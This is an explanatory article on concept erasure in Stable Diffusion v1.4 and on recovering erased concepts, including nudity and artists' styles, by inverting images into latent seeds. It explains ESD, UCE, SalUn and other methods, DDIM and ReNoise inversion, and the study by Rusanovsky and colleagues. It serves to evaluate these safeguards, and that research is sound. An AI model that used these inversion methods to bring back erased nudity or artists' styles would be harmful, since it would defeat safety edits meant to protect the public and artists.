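# Latent seeds found by inversion and what they show about concepts erased from diffusion models

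## What are concept erasure and latent seeds?

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a kind of object, or nudity. Developers train these generators on very large collections of internet pictures, and the finished models can imitate living artists or produce pornography. Retraining on a cleaned collection is slow and expensive, so researchers look for smaller edits to the finished model. They usually experiment on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model with public weights. This diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing that noise in steps. The array of starting noise is the latent seed.

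Experiments with churches show why the seed matters. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) edited Stable Diffusion so that it would stop drawing them. A classifier recognized no church in 99.6% of the images that the edited model made when asked for one. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) took a church model edited with the same method and a set of church pictures, and computed for each picture a seed from which the edited model should reproduce it. Given those seeds, and the pictures' captions as prompts, the model rebuilt the churches. A detector found a church in 96% of the rebuilt images, the same share as for the unedited model. Whether this means that the edit left the model's knowledge of churches in place depends on how diffusion models work and on what "erased" means.

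### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller array, the latent $z_0$, and a decoder turns a latent back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 the latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries. Rombach and colleagues train the encoder and decoder first, then train a diffusion model that works on latents. The erasure methods described below don't change the encoder or decoder.

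The denoiser is the network that does the drawing. To train it, developers take the latent of a training picture and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, often 1,000. As $t$ increases, the fixed coefficient $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $z_1$ is almost the clean latent and $z_T$ is almost pure noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes the noisy latent, the step number and the text $c$, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$. To generate a picture, the user draws a seed $z_T$ from the standard normal distribution (16,384 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1) and applies the denoiser repeatedly until a clean latent remains for the decoder.

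Text reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Each cross-attention layer then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the picture in progress, while two weight matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, produce the keys $K$ and the values $V$ from the text vectors. Every location in the picture has a query. Comparing that query with the keys of all the words gives a set of weights that sum to one, and the layer passes on the words' values mixed in those proportions. Whoever changes $W_K$ and $W_V$ changes what words do to the picture, and several erasure methods change little else.

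Most users also apply classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, randomly replace the description with an empty token during training, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a description and without one. At generation time they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

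Here $w$ sets the guidance strength and $\varnothing$ stands for the null text, which in Stable Diffusion is the empty prompt. If the prompt is also empty, the two predictions are the same and guidance has no effect. The image then depends on the seed and the model's weights.

### Why the seed fixes the picture

Early diffusion samplers added a little fresh noise at every step, and the same seed could therefore end in many different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, worked out a family of samplers that all use the same trained denoiser and differ in how much fresh noise they inject. Setting that amount to zero gives the sampler known as DDIM:

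$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;e, \qquad \hat z = \big(z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;e\big)\big/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$$

$e$ is short for the denoiser's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, and $\hat z$ is the current estimate of the clean latent, found by subtracting that noise. Both equations are deterministic, and the term with $e$ in the first one adds some of the predicted noise back, at the slightly lower level of step $t-1$.

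If the number of steps and the guidance strength are fixed, the final picture depends only on the seed $z_T$, the prompt $c$ and the weights $\theta$. We can write it as $x = \mathrm{Dec}(G_\theta(z_T, c))$, where $G_\theta$ is the whole chain of steps. Song and colleagues found that pictures made from the same seed with different numbers of steps share high-level features, so the seed determines much of the content.

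Because generation is a function, we can also ask which seed leads to a given picture under a given prompt and set of weights. DDIM inversion finds an approximate answer by running the sampler backwards. An erasure edit changes $\theta$, and with it the whole map from seeds to pictures, so a seed that produced a church in the original model may not produce one in the edited model, and the search has to start again. The sampler also accepts any array of 16,384 numbers, including arrays that no random draw would plausibly produce.

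### The main families of erasure methods

**Fine-tuning away from a prompt.** Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, proposed, needs only the concept's name. They keep a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and train the edited one toward a new target for that name:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

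ESD trains reversed guidance into the model's weights, so that the concept's name pushes the picture away from the concept with strength $\eta$. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights and suits artists' names. ESD-u trains the other weights and suits nudity or objects, because those layers help to form a thing even when the prompt does not mention it. Both variants set a target only for the prediction under the concept's name, so any change under the null text is a side effect of shared weights. Ablating Concepts (AC), from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), replaces the concept with another one. It pairs a prompt such as "photo of Grumpy Cat" with pictures of ordinary cats and retrains the model on the mismatched pairs.

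**Closed-form edits.** *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, a method that involves no training. UCE solves a least-squares problem for new versions of $W_K$ and $W_V$, which takes less than a minute. These are chosen so that the text vector of an erased name produces the keys and values of a substitute, while a list of protected names keeps its old ones. For example, an artist's name produces the keys and values of "art". According to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), RECE alternates this kind of edit with a search for a text vector that works against it.

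**Unlearning methods that select weights.** SalUn measures how strongly each weight affects the training loss on pictures of the concept and, by default, changes only the more influential half. It trains those weights so that the model's predictions for the concept's prompt match its predictions for another prompt, and it also trains normally on the remaining pictures to protect everything else. Scissorhands also selects weights by their sensitivity. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups both methods with EraseDiff as general unlearning frameworks that their developers adapted to concepts.

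**Adapter methods** train small add-on modules. SPM uses a one-dimensional adapter, while MACE trains a separate low-rank adapter for each concept and then merges them all into the model in closed form. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) credits MACE with removing up to 100 concepts and saving memory, but *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says that training one adapter per concept takes a lot of computation.

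Users soon found odd prompts that brought erased concepts back, so researchers began including such attacks in training. Receler, AdvUnlearn and STEREO are among these adversarially trained methods. The first two build on ESD and add terms that preserve other concepts. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUnlearn resists attacks best when it edits the text encoder. That version leaves the denoiser unchanged.

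### How researchers usually test an erased model

The standard test is to prompt the edited model with the concept's name, draw seeds at random, and count how many images show the concept. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased one object class from each of ten models, generated 500 images per class with the prompt "an image of a [class name]", and used an ImageNet classifier to identify the main object in each image. On average, the classifier recognized the erased class in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2% before the edit. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used five prompt templates with 30 random seeds each. An object detector found the target in 96.1% of the original model's images, compared with 26.5% after erasure with ESD, 18.5% with UCE and 15.0% with Receler.

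Such figures depend a lot on the set-up. Gandikota and colleagues report that their model trained to erase churches still drew recognizable ones 54.2% of the time, losing details such as crosses but keeping the buildings. Fan and colleagues also tested ESD on churches, with nearly the same prompt and the same type of classifier, and got 1.4%. The difference presumably comes from how each team trained its model. The baseline also matters, because the classifier recognized only 73.8% of the original model's churches.

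A larger gap is that the test samples only random seeds under one prompt. If none of 500 random seeds gives a church, the true rate for that prompt is probably below 0.6% (the usual 95% bound). That is good evidence that churches have become rare under the prompt, but it doesn't show whether particular seeds, other prompts or the null text still lead to one. Weng and colleagues complain that most methods have been tested only against text prompts, although people who edit existing pictures routinely start from a computed seed.

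### Three meanings of "erased"

Authors use the word for at least three different claims. Two of them concern the same quantity, the probability that a random seed leads to the concept under a prompt $c$:

$$p_\theta(c) = \Pr_{z_T\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\mathrm{Dec}(G_\theta(z_T,c))\ \text{shows the concept}\big]$$

Here, *the model refuses the request* means that $p_\theta(c)$ is small for prompts that name the concept, though the model still draws something. The standard test measures $p_\theta(c)$ directly for these prompts.

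*The model rarely produces the concept* when $p_\theta(c)$ is also small for other prompts, including paraphrases, unrelated descriptions and the null text. Some tests cover part of this range. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts, many of which never mention it. The original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u produced 134.

*The model lacks the knowledge* when its weights no longer contain what it learned in training about how the concept looks. A low $p_\theta(c)$ does not establish this, because the model may still be able to generate a church from seeds that random sampling rarely finds. The ESD paper nonetheless describes its method as removing the concept from the parameters, which would make the weights safe to distribute. Xiang and colleagues object that the field has confused cutting the link between a word and a picture with removing the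 visual knowledge behind the picture.

Rusanovsky and colleagues consider a concept forgotten when the model can no longer produce a picture of it from a reasonably likely seed, a definition that matches none of these claims. They count any ability to produce such a picture as memory, whether it comes from the training pictures or from generalization. A model could fail their test and still satisfy the second claim, since one likely seed that produces the concept is little evidence of how many random seeds would. Such a model could conceivably satisfy the third claim too, if a network can rebuild a church without having learned about churches.

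The natural standard for the third claim is a model that was never trained on the concept. Fan and colleagues treat retraining from scratch without the unwanted data as the gold standard of unlearning, and they did this with a small model trained on 32-pixel images. When prompted for an airplane, the model retrained without airplanes produced unrelated images, and the quality of its other classes held up. They skipped this comparison for Stable Diffusion because retraining it would take too much compute. The closest substitute is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on data filtered to remove explicit images. On the same 4,703 prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts.

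## How is an image turned back into a seed?

DDIM inversion starts from the clean latent $z_0$ of the target image and raises the noise level one step at a time until it reaches the seed $z_T$. Each step should exactly undo one step of the sampler. Standard inversion does this only approximately, and most later methods try to reduce the error.

### Deriving the backward step

With $e$ again short for the denoiser's noise prediction, the two DDIM equations combine into

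$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\,\big(z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;e\big) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;e$$

Multiplying both sides by $\sqrt{\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}}$ and collecting the noise terms gives

$$z_t = C_1\,z_{t-1} + C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

$$C_1=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}},\qquad C_2=\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t\,(1-\alpha_{t-1})}{\alpha_{t-1}}}$$

$C_1$ shrinks the latent a little, and $C_2$ sets how much predicted noise to add. The rearrangement is exact but circular, because computing $z_t$ requires the denoiser's prediction at $z_t$ itself.

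Standard DDIM inversion avoids this circularity by using the noise predicted at $z_{t-1}$, which is already available. (Papers differ on whether the denoiser then receives the step number $t$ or $t-1$.) The justification comes from Song and colleagues, who noticed that a DDIM step resembles Euler's method, which solves a differential equation by taking short, straight steps. If the steps are short enough, the predicted noise barely changes from one noise level to the next.

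An example with a single number in place of the latent shows the size of the error. Suppose $\alpha$ falls from 0.9 at step $t-1$ to 0.8 at step $t$, $z_{t-1}=1$, and the denoiser halves its input, so $\epsilon(z)=0.5z$. Then $C_1=0.9428$ and $C_2=0.1491$. The standard approximation evaluates the denoiser at 1 and gives $z_t = 1.0173$. Evaluating it at 1.0173 instead gives $z_t = 1.0186$, and repeating this with 1.0186 gives 1.0187. The exact answer, from solving $z = 0.9428 + 0.0745z$, is also 1.0187 to four decimals. Each repeat multiplies the remaining error by 0.0745, so two are enough.

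If the sampler takes its ordinary step from 1.0173, it lands on 0.9986 instead of 1. A single loss of 0.14% hardly matters, but 50 steps that each lost the same share would lose about 6.6% in total. In a real model, earlier errors also cause later ones, because every step after the first starts from a latent that is already slightly wrong, so the denoiser predicts noise for a point off the true path.

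The errors also don't reliably cancel. In *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that raising the noise level changes a latent in a partly predictable way, with the picture fading and the noise growing. This makes $z_{t-1}$ a biased stand-in for $z_t$. Their method estimates $z_t$ from the known $z_0$ and the denoiser's error at the previous step, then evaluates the denoiser at that estimate.

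### Solving each step more exactly

Another repair is to keep substituting, as in the example. *ReNoise* (Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) does this at every noise level. It makes the standard estimate of $z_t$, runs the denoiser on that estimate, and uses the new prediction to step up again from the same $z_{t-1}$. After several rounds, it takes a weighted average of the estimates because they don't always approach the answer steadily.

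Repeated substitution doesn't always converge. It converges when a change in $z_t$ produces a smaller change on the right-hand side of the equation, as with the factor of 0.0745 above. A denoiser's training doesn't guarantee this, as Garibi and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that the estimates converged in tests on 32 images.

Extra rounds can make the result less accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error, so 30 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 3% of the range and 20 dB to 10%. Chen and colleagues tried repetition without averaging on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.4. PSNR rose from 33.06 dB with one extra round to 33.66 dB with three, then fell to 33.61 dB with four. Rusanovsky and colleagues saw a much steeper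 drop with ReNoise on one church picture, from 26.3 dB with five rounds per step to 16.9 dB with ten, and settled on 50 steps with five rounds each.

Xiang and colleagues treat the same equation as something to minimize. Their method, TINA, looks at each step for the $z_t$ with the smallest mismatch between the two sides:

$$\mathcal L(z_t)=\big\|\,C_1 z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\,\big\|^2$$

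This fixed-point loss reaches zero when $z_t$ is a fixed point, meaning that the right-hand side of the backward equation returns the same $z_t$ that went in. TINA starts from the standard estimate and takes 25 gradient steps at each of 50 noise levels, or 1,250 per picture. AdamW, the optimizer, moves each entry by roughly the learning rate of 0.001 per gradient step, so an entry shifts by about 0.025 at most at any one noise level, which is small compared with the entries of a random seed, typically around 1 in size. Gradient descent can make progress where repeated substitution would not settle, though it may also stop short of a solution. On one erased model, cutting the number of iterations lowered TINA's recovery rate from 70% to 46%.

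TINA runs the whole inversion under the null text, with no caption, because an erased model steers away from the concept's name during inversion too. However, *TINA+*, a 2026 extension by Xiang and colleagues, shows that plain DDIM inversion under the null text fails to recover the target faithfully even on the original model. They attribute this to small errors compounding faster without the caption, which normally constrains the noise predictions.

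### Null-text inversion

Null-text inversion is a different procedure, despite its name. Mokady and colleagues developed it for editing pictures with strong guidance. Editing software usually expresses guidance as a scale equal to $1+w$, so a scale of 1 means the plain prediction with the caption. A common setting is 7.5. According to Garibi and colleagues, Mokady's group observed that guidance magnifies the accumulated error of DDIM inversion. A seed that works reasonably well at scale 1 can give a poor reconstruction at 7.5.

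*Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024) sets out the procedure as an algorithm:

1. Run plain DDIM inversion at scale 1 and store every latent along the way.
2. Start sampling from the resulting seed at scale 7.5, with the picture's caption as the prompt. Before each step, adjust the vectors that represent the null text by gradient descent, so that the sampler's next latent comes as close as possible to the stored one.
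3. Take the step, then use the adjusted vectors as the starting point for the next adjustment.

The output is the seed plus a separate set of null-text vectors for each step. *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) describes the effect as realigning the sampling path with the inversion path.

Tuning the null-text vectors doesn't change the seed found by plain DDIM inversion, so all the improvement comes from the vectors, which can hold a lot of information. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the null text is represented by 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, so 50 steps provide almost three million adjustable numbers, compared with 16,384 in the seed. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence of what the seed and the tuned vectors can do together, and weaker evidence about the seed alone.

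Some of the tuning may only cancel the guidance. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) argues that the sampling path stays closest to the stored one when the tuned null text and the caption give the same prediction, so the caption's vectors can replace the tuned ones without any optimization. The two terms in the guidance formula are then equal, and guidance has no effect at any scale.

Rusanovsky and colleagues tried both approaches. On the original model, ReNoise reconstructed their nudity images at 34.2 dB and null-text inversion reconstructed them at 30.1 dB. They used ReNoise for their main experiments.

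### What limits a rebuilt picture

Some of the loss comes from the encoder and decoder, which discard detail regardless of the seed or the denoiser. Comparing a picture with its encoded and decoded copy measures this loss, and erasure edits that leave both parts unchanged can't affect it. In one experiment, Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid the encoder by searching directly for a latent that decodes to the target, using 3,000 optimization steps.

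Inversion error is the gap between the seed a method finds and a seed that would reproduce the latent exactly. Researchers can measure it cleanly on pictures the model made from a known seed, because an exact seed then exists. A photograph may not have one because, as Garibi and colleagues note, a real picture need not lie within the range of pictures the model produces.

The remaining factor is the model's own ability, which a test of erased knowledge is meant to measure. Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to it. If inversion solves the backward equation exactly at every noise level, the sampler must return from $z_T$ through every intermediate latent to $z_0$, because the sampling step is the same equation rearranged. This is true whatever the model's weights are. The "denoiser" in the scalar example only halves its input and has learned nothing about any picture, yet the sampler still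 returns from the exact solution to 1. So where exact solutions exist, what the model has learned can show only in the kind of seed that inversion finds, particularly in whether that seed resembles the noise from which the model normally starts.

PSNR also depends on the subject. With ReNoise on the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, Rusanovsky and colleagues measured averages of 34.2 dB for nudity, 32.5 dB for parachutes, 28.7 dB for churches and 27.6 dB for pictures in Van Gogh's style. They attribute the differences to texture, since bricks and brushstrokes are harder to reproduce than skin or sky. A score of 28 dB from an erased model is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's score on the same pictures.

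### Good pictures from the wrong seeds

How ReNoise compares with plain inversion depends on how much computation each gets. On SDXL, Chen and colleagues report 33.1 dB for ReNoise and 31.2 dB for plain DDIM inversion, but ReNoise ran the denoiser three times as often. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) gave each method about 50 denoiser runs on the same model, and plain inversion did better. It reached 27.6 dB, while three versions of ReNoise scored between 22.4 and 25.6 dB.

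A method can rebuild a picture well and still miss the original seed. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated pictures from random seeds and tried to recover the seeds, using three models trained on faces, bedrooms and churches. Their own method uses 1,000 gradient updates on the first inversion step, searching for the $z_1$ from which the sampler would produce the clean picture, and repeated substitution for the later steps. The table gives mean squared errors.

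| Method | Faces: seed | Faces: picture | Churches: seed | Churches: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.71 | 0.031 |
| ReNoise | 0.88 | 0.00002 | 0.38 | 0.0003 |
| Method of Zeng and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 0.24 | 0.0002 |

A guess of all zeros would have a seed error of about 1, so on faces, ReNoise's seeds are barely closer to the true ones than zeros would be. Yet its pictures are almost perfect, with an error about 1,400 times smaller than that of plain inversion. Zeng and colleagues conclude that plain inversion generally comes closer to the true seed than methods based on repeated substitution, but their figures support this only for faces, since ReNoise comes closer for churches and bedrooms.

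They also generated pictures from the point halfway between each true seed and the recovered one. If the two seeds were close together, the halfway point should give nearly the same picture. On faces, ReNoise had an error of 1.30, and the pictures were often corrupted. Plain inversion had an error of 0.45 and the new method 0.14. So two seeds can produce almost the same face even when the seed halfway between them produces a corrupted image.

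ReNoise finds a seed that works, but the same picture may have another seed that looks quite different and has a different likelihood, which complicates any judgment based on the recovered seed. The result may not carry over fully to Stable Diffusion, because the models tested work directly on pixels and take no text. More accurate inversion also takes longer. With 50 steps on one graphics card, plain inversion took about 1.5 seconds, ReNoise with ten rounds took 32 seconds, and the new method took 76 seconds.

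### Traces of the picture in the seed

A true random seed has no spatial pattern, but inverted seeds often do. Staniszewski and colleagues measured correlations between positions in 8 × 8 patches and averaged the 20 largest absolute values. Random noise scores about 0.04 by chance. Seeds from plain DDIM inversion scored 0.16 for SDXL, 0.10 for DiT (a model with a transformer as its denoiser) and 0.50 for DeepFloyd IF, which works on pixels. A small latent diffusion model trained on faces scored 0.045, barely above noise. The problem varies a lot between models, and they did not test Stable Diffusion v1.4.

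The numbers in an inverted seed vary too little in areas that correspond to smooth parts of the image, such as sky, sea or plain backgrounds. For SDXL, their standard deviation was 0.87 in smooth areas and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1 for random noise. For DiT, it was 0.43 in smooth areas and 0.54 elsewhere. The outline of the head remained visible in the seeds that Zeng and colleagues recovered for faces with ReNoise.

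Most of this damage happens at the start of inversion. Staniszewski and colleagues compared the denoiser's predictions during inversion with the correct ones for 4,000 images, and found that the error in smooth areas built up mainly in the first 10% of steps. The first step of standard inversion runs the denoiser on the clean latent, which contains none of the noise the denoiser is supposed to predict. Zeng and colleagues still saw large errors near the clean latent with 1,000 steps, so shorter steps don't solve the problem.

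One remedy is to skip those steps. Staniszewski and colleagues add random noise to $z_0$, as in training, and begin inverting from there. For DiT, replacing the first of 50 steps lowered the correlation from 0.16 to 0.04, the level of random noise, without raising the average reconstruction error. For SDXL, two steps had to be replaced, and PSNR fell by about 2 dB. Each draw of noise leads to a different seed, so one image has many possible seeds. TINA+ starts in the same way and adds a penalty on latents that become too small for their noise level.

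To reduce the pattern, ReNoise instead nudges the predicted noise toward the statistics of random noise, partly by penalizing correlations between pixels. In the equal-budget comparison on SDXL, this lowered the correlation modestly, from 0.16 with plain inversion to between 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.08 for random noise. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that such penalties made almost no difference to their results.

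An inverted seed can carry some of the original picture into a new one. Staniszewski and colleagues generated pictures with DeepFloyd IF, inverted them, and then ran the model from the inverted seeds with unrelated prompts. Measured with an image-recognition network, the new pictures' similarity to the originals was 0.42, compared with 0.34 when the model started from the true seeds with the same new prompts. So when a model reconstructs a picture from an inverted seed, the seed supplies part of the image.

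A seed's likelihood doesn't necessarily show whether the seed contains a pattern. The standard normal density depends only on the sum of the squared entries, so rearranging the seed's 16,384 entries in any order leaves it unchanged. A seed that contains the outline of a head can therefore have exactly the same likelihood as one without any pattern.

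## What did the first study of inverted seeds find?

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested the hypothesis, based on their definition of forgetting, that a model that has forgotten a concept should have no likely seed from which it generates a good picture of that concept. By their own measure of likelihood, they found such seeds for all nine erasure methods they tested, and they concluded that the models had not forgotten. However, the original, unedited model got almost the same scores as the erased ones. The edits may have removed nothing, or the test may give similar scores regardless of what a model has learned.

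### Models, concepts and target images

The six concepts are nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish). Four of the nine methods cover all six: ESD, SPM, AdvUnlearn and Forget-Me-Not (FMN), which trains the model to reduce cross-attention to the concept. SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff cover all except Van Gogh's style, UCE covers nudity and Van Gogh's style, and AC covers only Van Gogh's style. This makes 42 pairs of method and concept, all based on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

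Rusanovsky and colleagues use ReNoise to invert each target image through the erased model, with the image's caption as the prompt. They then generate a new image from the resulting seed with the same model, compare it with the target, run a concept detector on the new image and compute the seed's likelihood. They also invert reference images that don't show the concept, taken from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. Finally, they repeat everything with the original model.

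The target images follow the protocol of *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether altered prompts could bring erased concepts back. Zhang and colleagues used 142 nudity prompts from a public collection, 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style and 50 prompts from GPT-4 for each kind of object. They made their target images with the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, as did Xiang and colleagues when they adopted the protocol for TINA+. Rusanovsky and colleagues write only that they collected their data in the same manner, but their detection rates for objects and for Van Gogh are all even percentages, which fits 50 images per concept. With 50 images, 96% would mean 48 images, and a gap of two points would mean one image.

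So the targets are probably pictures that the original model generated, while the reference images are photographs. A difference between the two sets of seeds could come from this mismatch as well as from the concept.

### How likely is a single seed?

The likelihood score is the negative logarithm of the standard normal density at the seed. For a seed $z$ with $k$ entries,

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac{k}{2}\ln(2\pi)+\frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

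A lower score means a higher density. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, $k$ is 16,384 and the first term is always 15,056. The second term is half the seed's squared length. Each squared entry in a random seed averages 1, so the second term averages 8,192 and the score averages about 23,250. Each squared entry has a variance of 2, so half of it has a variance of 0.5. The 16,384 entries are independent, so the second term has a variance of 8,192 and a standard deviation of about 90. Nearly all random seeds therefore score between 22,980 and 23,520.

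The score depends only on the seed's length and is very sensitive to it. A random seed has a length of about 128. Making it 1% longer raises the score by about 165, almost two standard deviations, and making it 5% longer raises the score by 840, more than nine standard deviations.

Rusanovsky and colleagues report a score of 23,050 for one church seed recovered from a model with churches erased. This is 2.2 standard deviations below the average for random noise, and roughly one random seed in 70 would score lower. The seed's length is about 126.4, or 1.2% less than usual, which is a little unusual but well within what random sampling produces. Its probability density is slightly higher than that of typical noise.

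The study sets a threshold of 25 dB for a good picture but no threshold for a likely seed. Such a threshold would be awkward because the lowest possible score goes to an array of all zeros, which produces poor pictures. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore compare the scores of inverted seeds with those of true random noise, and use the photographs as a reference.

### The relative distance

Their comparison uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), which measures how far the values in one set have to move, on average, to match the values in another. If every seed in a set scored exactly 500 higher than a matching random seed, the EMD between the two sets of scores would be 500. With $E$ for the seeds of erased-concept images, $R$ for the seeds of reference images and $\mathcal N$ for random noise, the relative distance is

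$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

Rusanovsky and colleagues want an erasure method to push the concept into an unlikely region and leave other pictures where they were. That would make the numerator of the relative distance large and the denominator small, so they read a high value as good erasure. A value near 1 means that both sets lie equally far from random noise. They say that a value below 1 indicates something wrong with the model, and later add that it seems to show a concept erased only through its text. They illustrate the scale with two imaginary results, a successful erasure with a relative distance of 43 and an unsuccessful one with 2.49, where the two sets of scores overlap.

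The distances in the supplementary tables can't be ordinary earth mover's distances. For EraseDiff on nudity, the tables give 1,565,200 for the numerator and 2,896,000 for the denominator, although the scores are all around 24,000. An average shift can't be a hundred times larger than the values being shifted. The figures for ESD on Van Gogh are impossible for a different reason. The distance from the Van Gogh seeds to random noise is 369,000, and the distance from random noise to the photographs' seeds is 208,100. The direct distance between the two sets of seeds can't exceed the sum of these, 577,100, but the tables give 850,200.

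Both problems disappear if the printed values are squared distances. A histogram for EraseDiff supports this explanation, showing average scores of 24,400 for nudity seeds and 24,900 for photographs. Squaring the difference of 500 gives 250,000, close to the printed 269,100, and the different spreads of the two sets account for the rest. Standard software for this calculation squares the differences by default, which may explain the squared values.

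The ratios are still usable, but they exaggerate differences in distance. A relative distance of 2.49 means that the concept's seeds lie about 1.6 times as far from random noise as the photographs' seeds. For the hypothetical success, a relative distance of 43 means about 6.6 times as far. The distances below in NLL units are square roots of the printed figures.

### Erased models beside the original

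Each range in the table covers all the methods that Rusanovsky and colleagues tested on that concept.

| Concept | PSNR, erased (dB) | PSNR, original (dB) | Detected, erased | Detected, original | Relative distance, erased | Relative distance, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.05–34.32 | 34.21 | 100% | 100% | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Churches | 28.71–28.76 | 28.71 | 96% | 96% | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
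| Parachutes | 32.29–32.50 | 32.47 | 94–98% | 96% | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.40–31.41 | 31.41 | 76–78% | 78% | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |
| Garbage trucks | 28.93–29.01 | 28.97 | 80–86% | 82% | 1.05–1.94 | 1.98 |
| Van Gogh | 27.17–27.60 | 27.61 | 88% | 88% | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |

All 42 results pass the 25 dB threshold. Many erased models reconstruct their targets slightly better than the original model does, and the largest drop is 0.44 dB, for AdvUnlearn on Van Gogh. A score for how well each picture matches its caption stays within 0.01 of the original's value for every concept.

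The detector found a tench in 78% of the pictures that the original model rebuilt. Erasure can't explain the other 22%, because nothing had been erased from that model. Some target images may show the fish poorly, or the detector may miss it. Without this baseline, a score of 78% for an erased model would look like partial forgetting.

The highest relative distance is for ESD on parachutes. It is 2.49 in the study's main text, the same as for the imaginary failure, but 2.43 in the table, which matches the value calculated from the printed distances. Rusanovsky and colleagues interpret even this value as a considerable overlap between parachutes and ordinary photographs. The original model scores 2.17 on the same pictures, so erasure could account for at most a small part of the figure.

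Inverted seeds produce far more pictures of the erased concept than random seeds do. Zhang and colleagues tested ESD and FMN with ordinary prompts for the same four objects. The comparison is approximate because the two teams may not have used identical copies of each model.

| Concept | ESD, ordinary prompts | ESD, inverted seeds | FMN, ordinary prompts | FMN, inverted seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
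| Churches | 14% | 96% | 52% | 96% |
| Parachutes | 4% | 98% | 46% | 96% |
| Tench | 2% | 78% | 42% | 78% |
| Garbage trucks | 2% | 84% | 40% | 82% |

FMN is clearly the weaker method with ordinary prompts, since its models still drew the erased object in 40% to 52% of images, but the methods perform almost the same with inverted seeds. The 14% for ESD on churches is also far from the rates that Gandikota's and Fan's teams measured, so results with ordinary prompts vary much more between teams than results with inverted seeds vary between methods.

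### Did the edits remove nothing, or is the test insensitive?

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that erasure made the concept harder to generate from text, but that a suitable seed can still produce it. This fits methods such as UCE and ESD, which target the concept's name. If such an edit does not affect the rest of the model's ability to draw, the erased model should match the original whenever the seed, rather than the prompt, specifies the concept. This would also explain why weak and strong methods give similar results here. They would differ in how thoroughly they break the link between the word and the object, but both would leave intact what the model learned about how the object looks.

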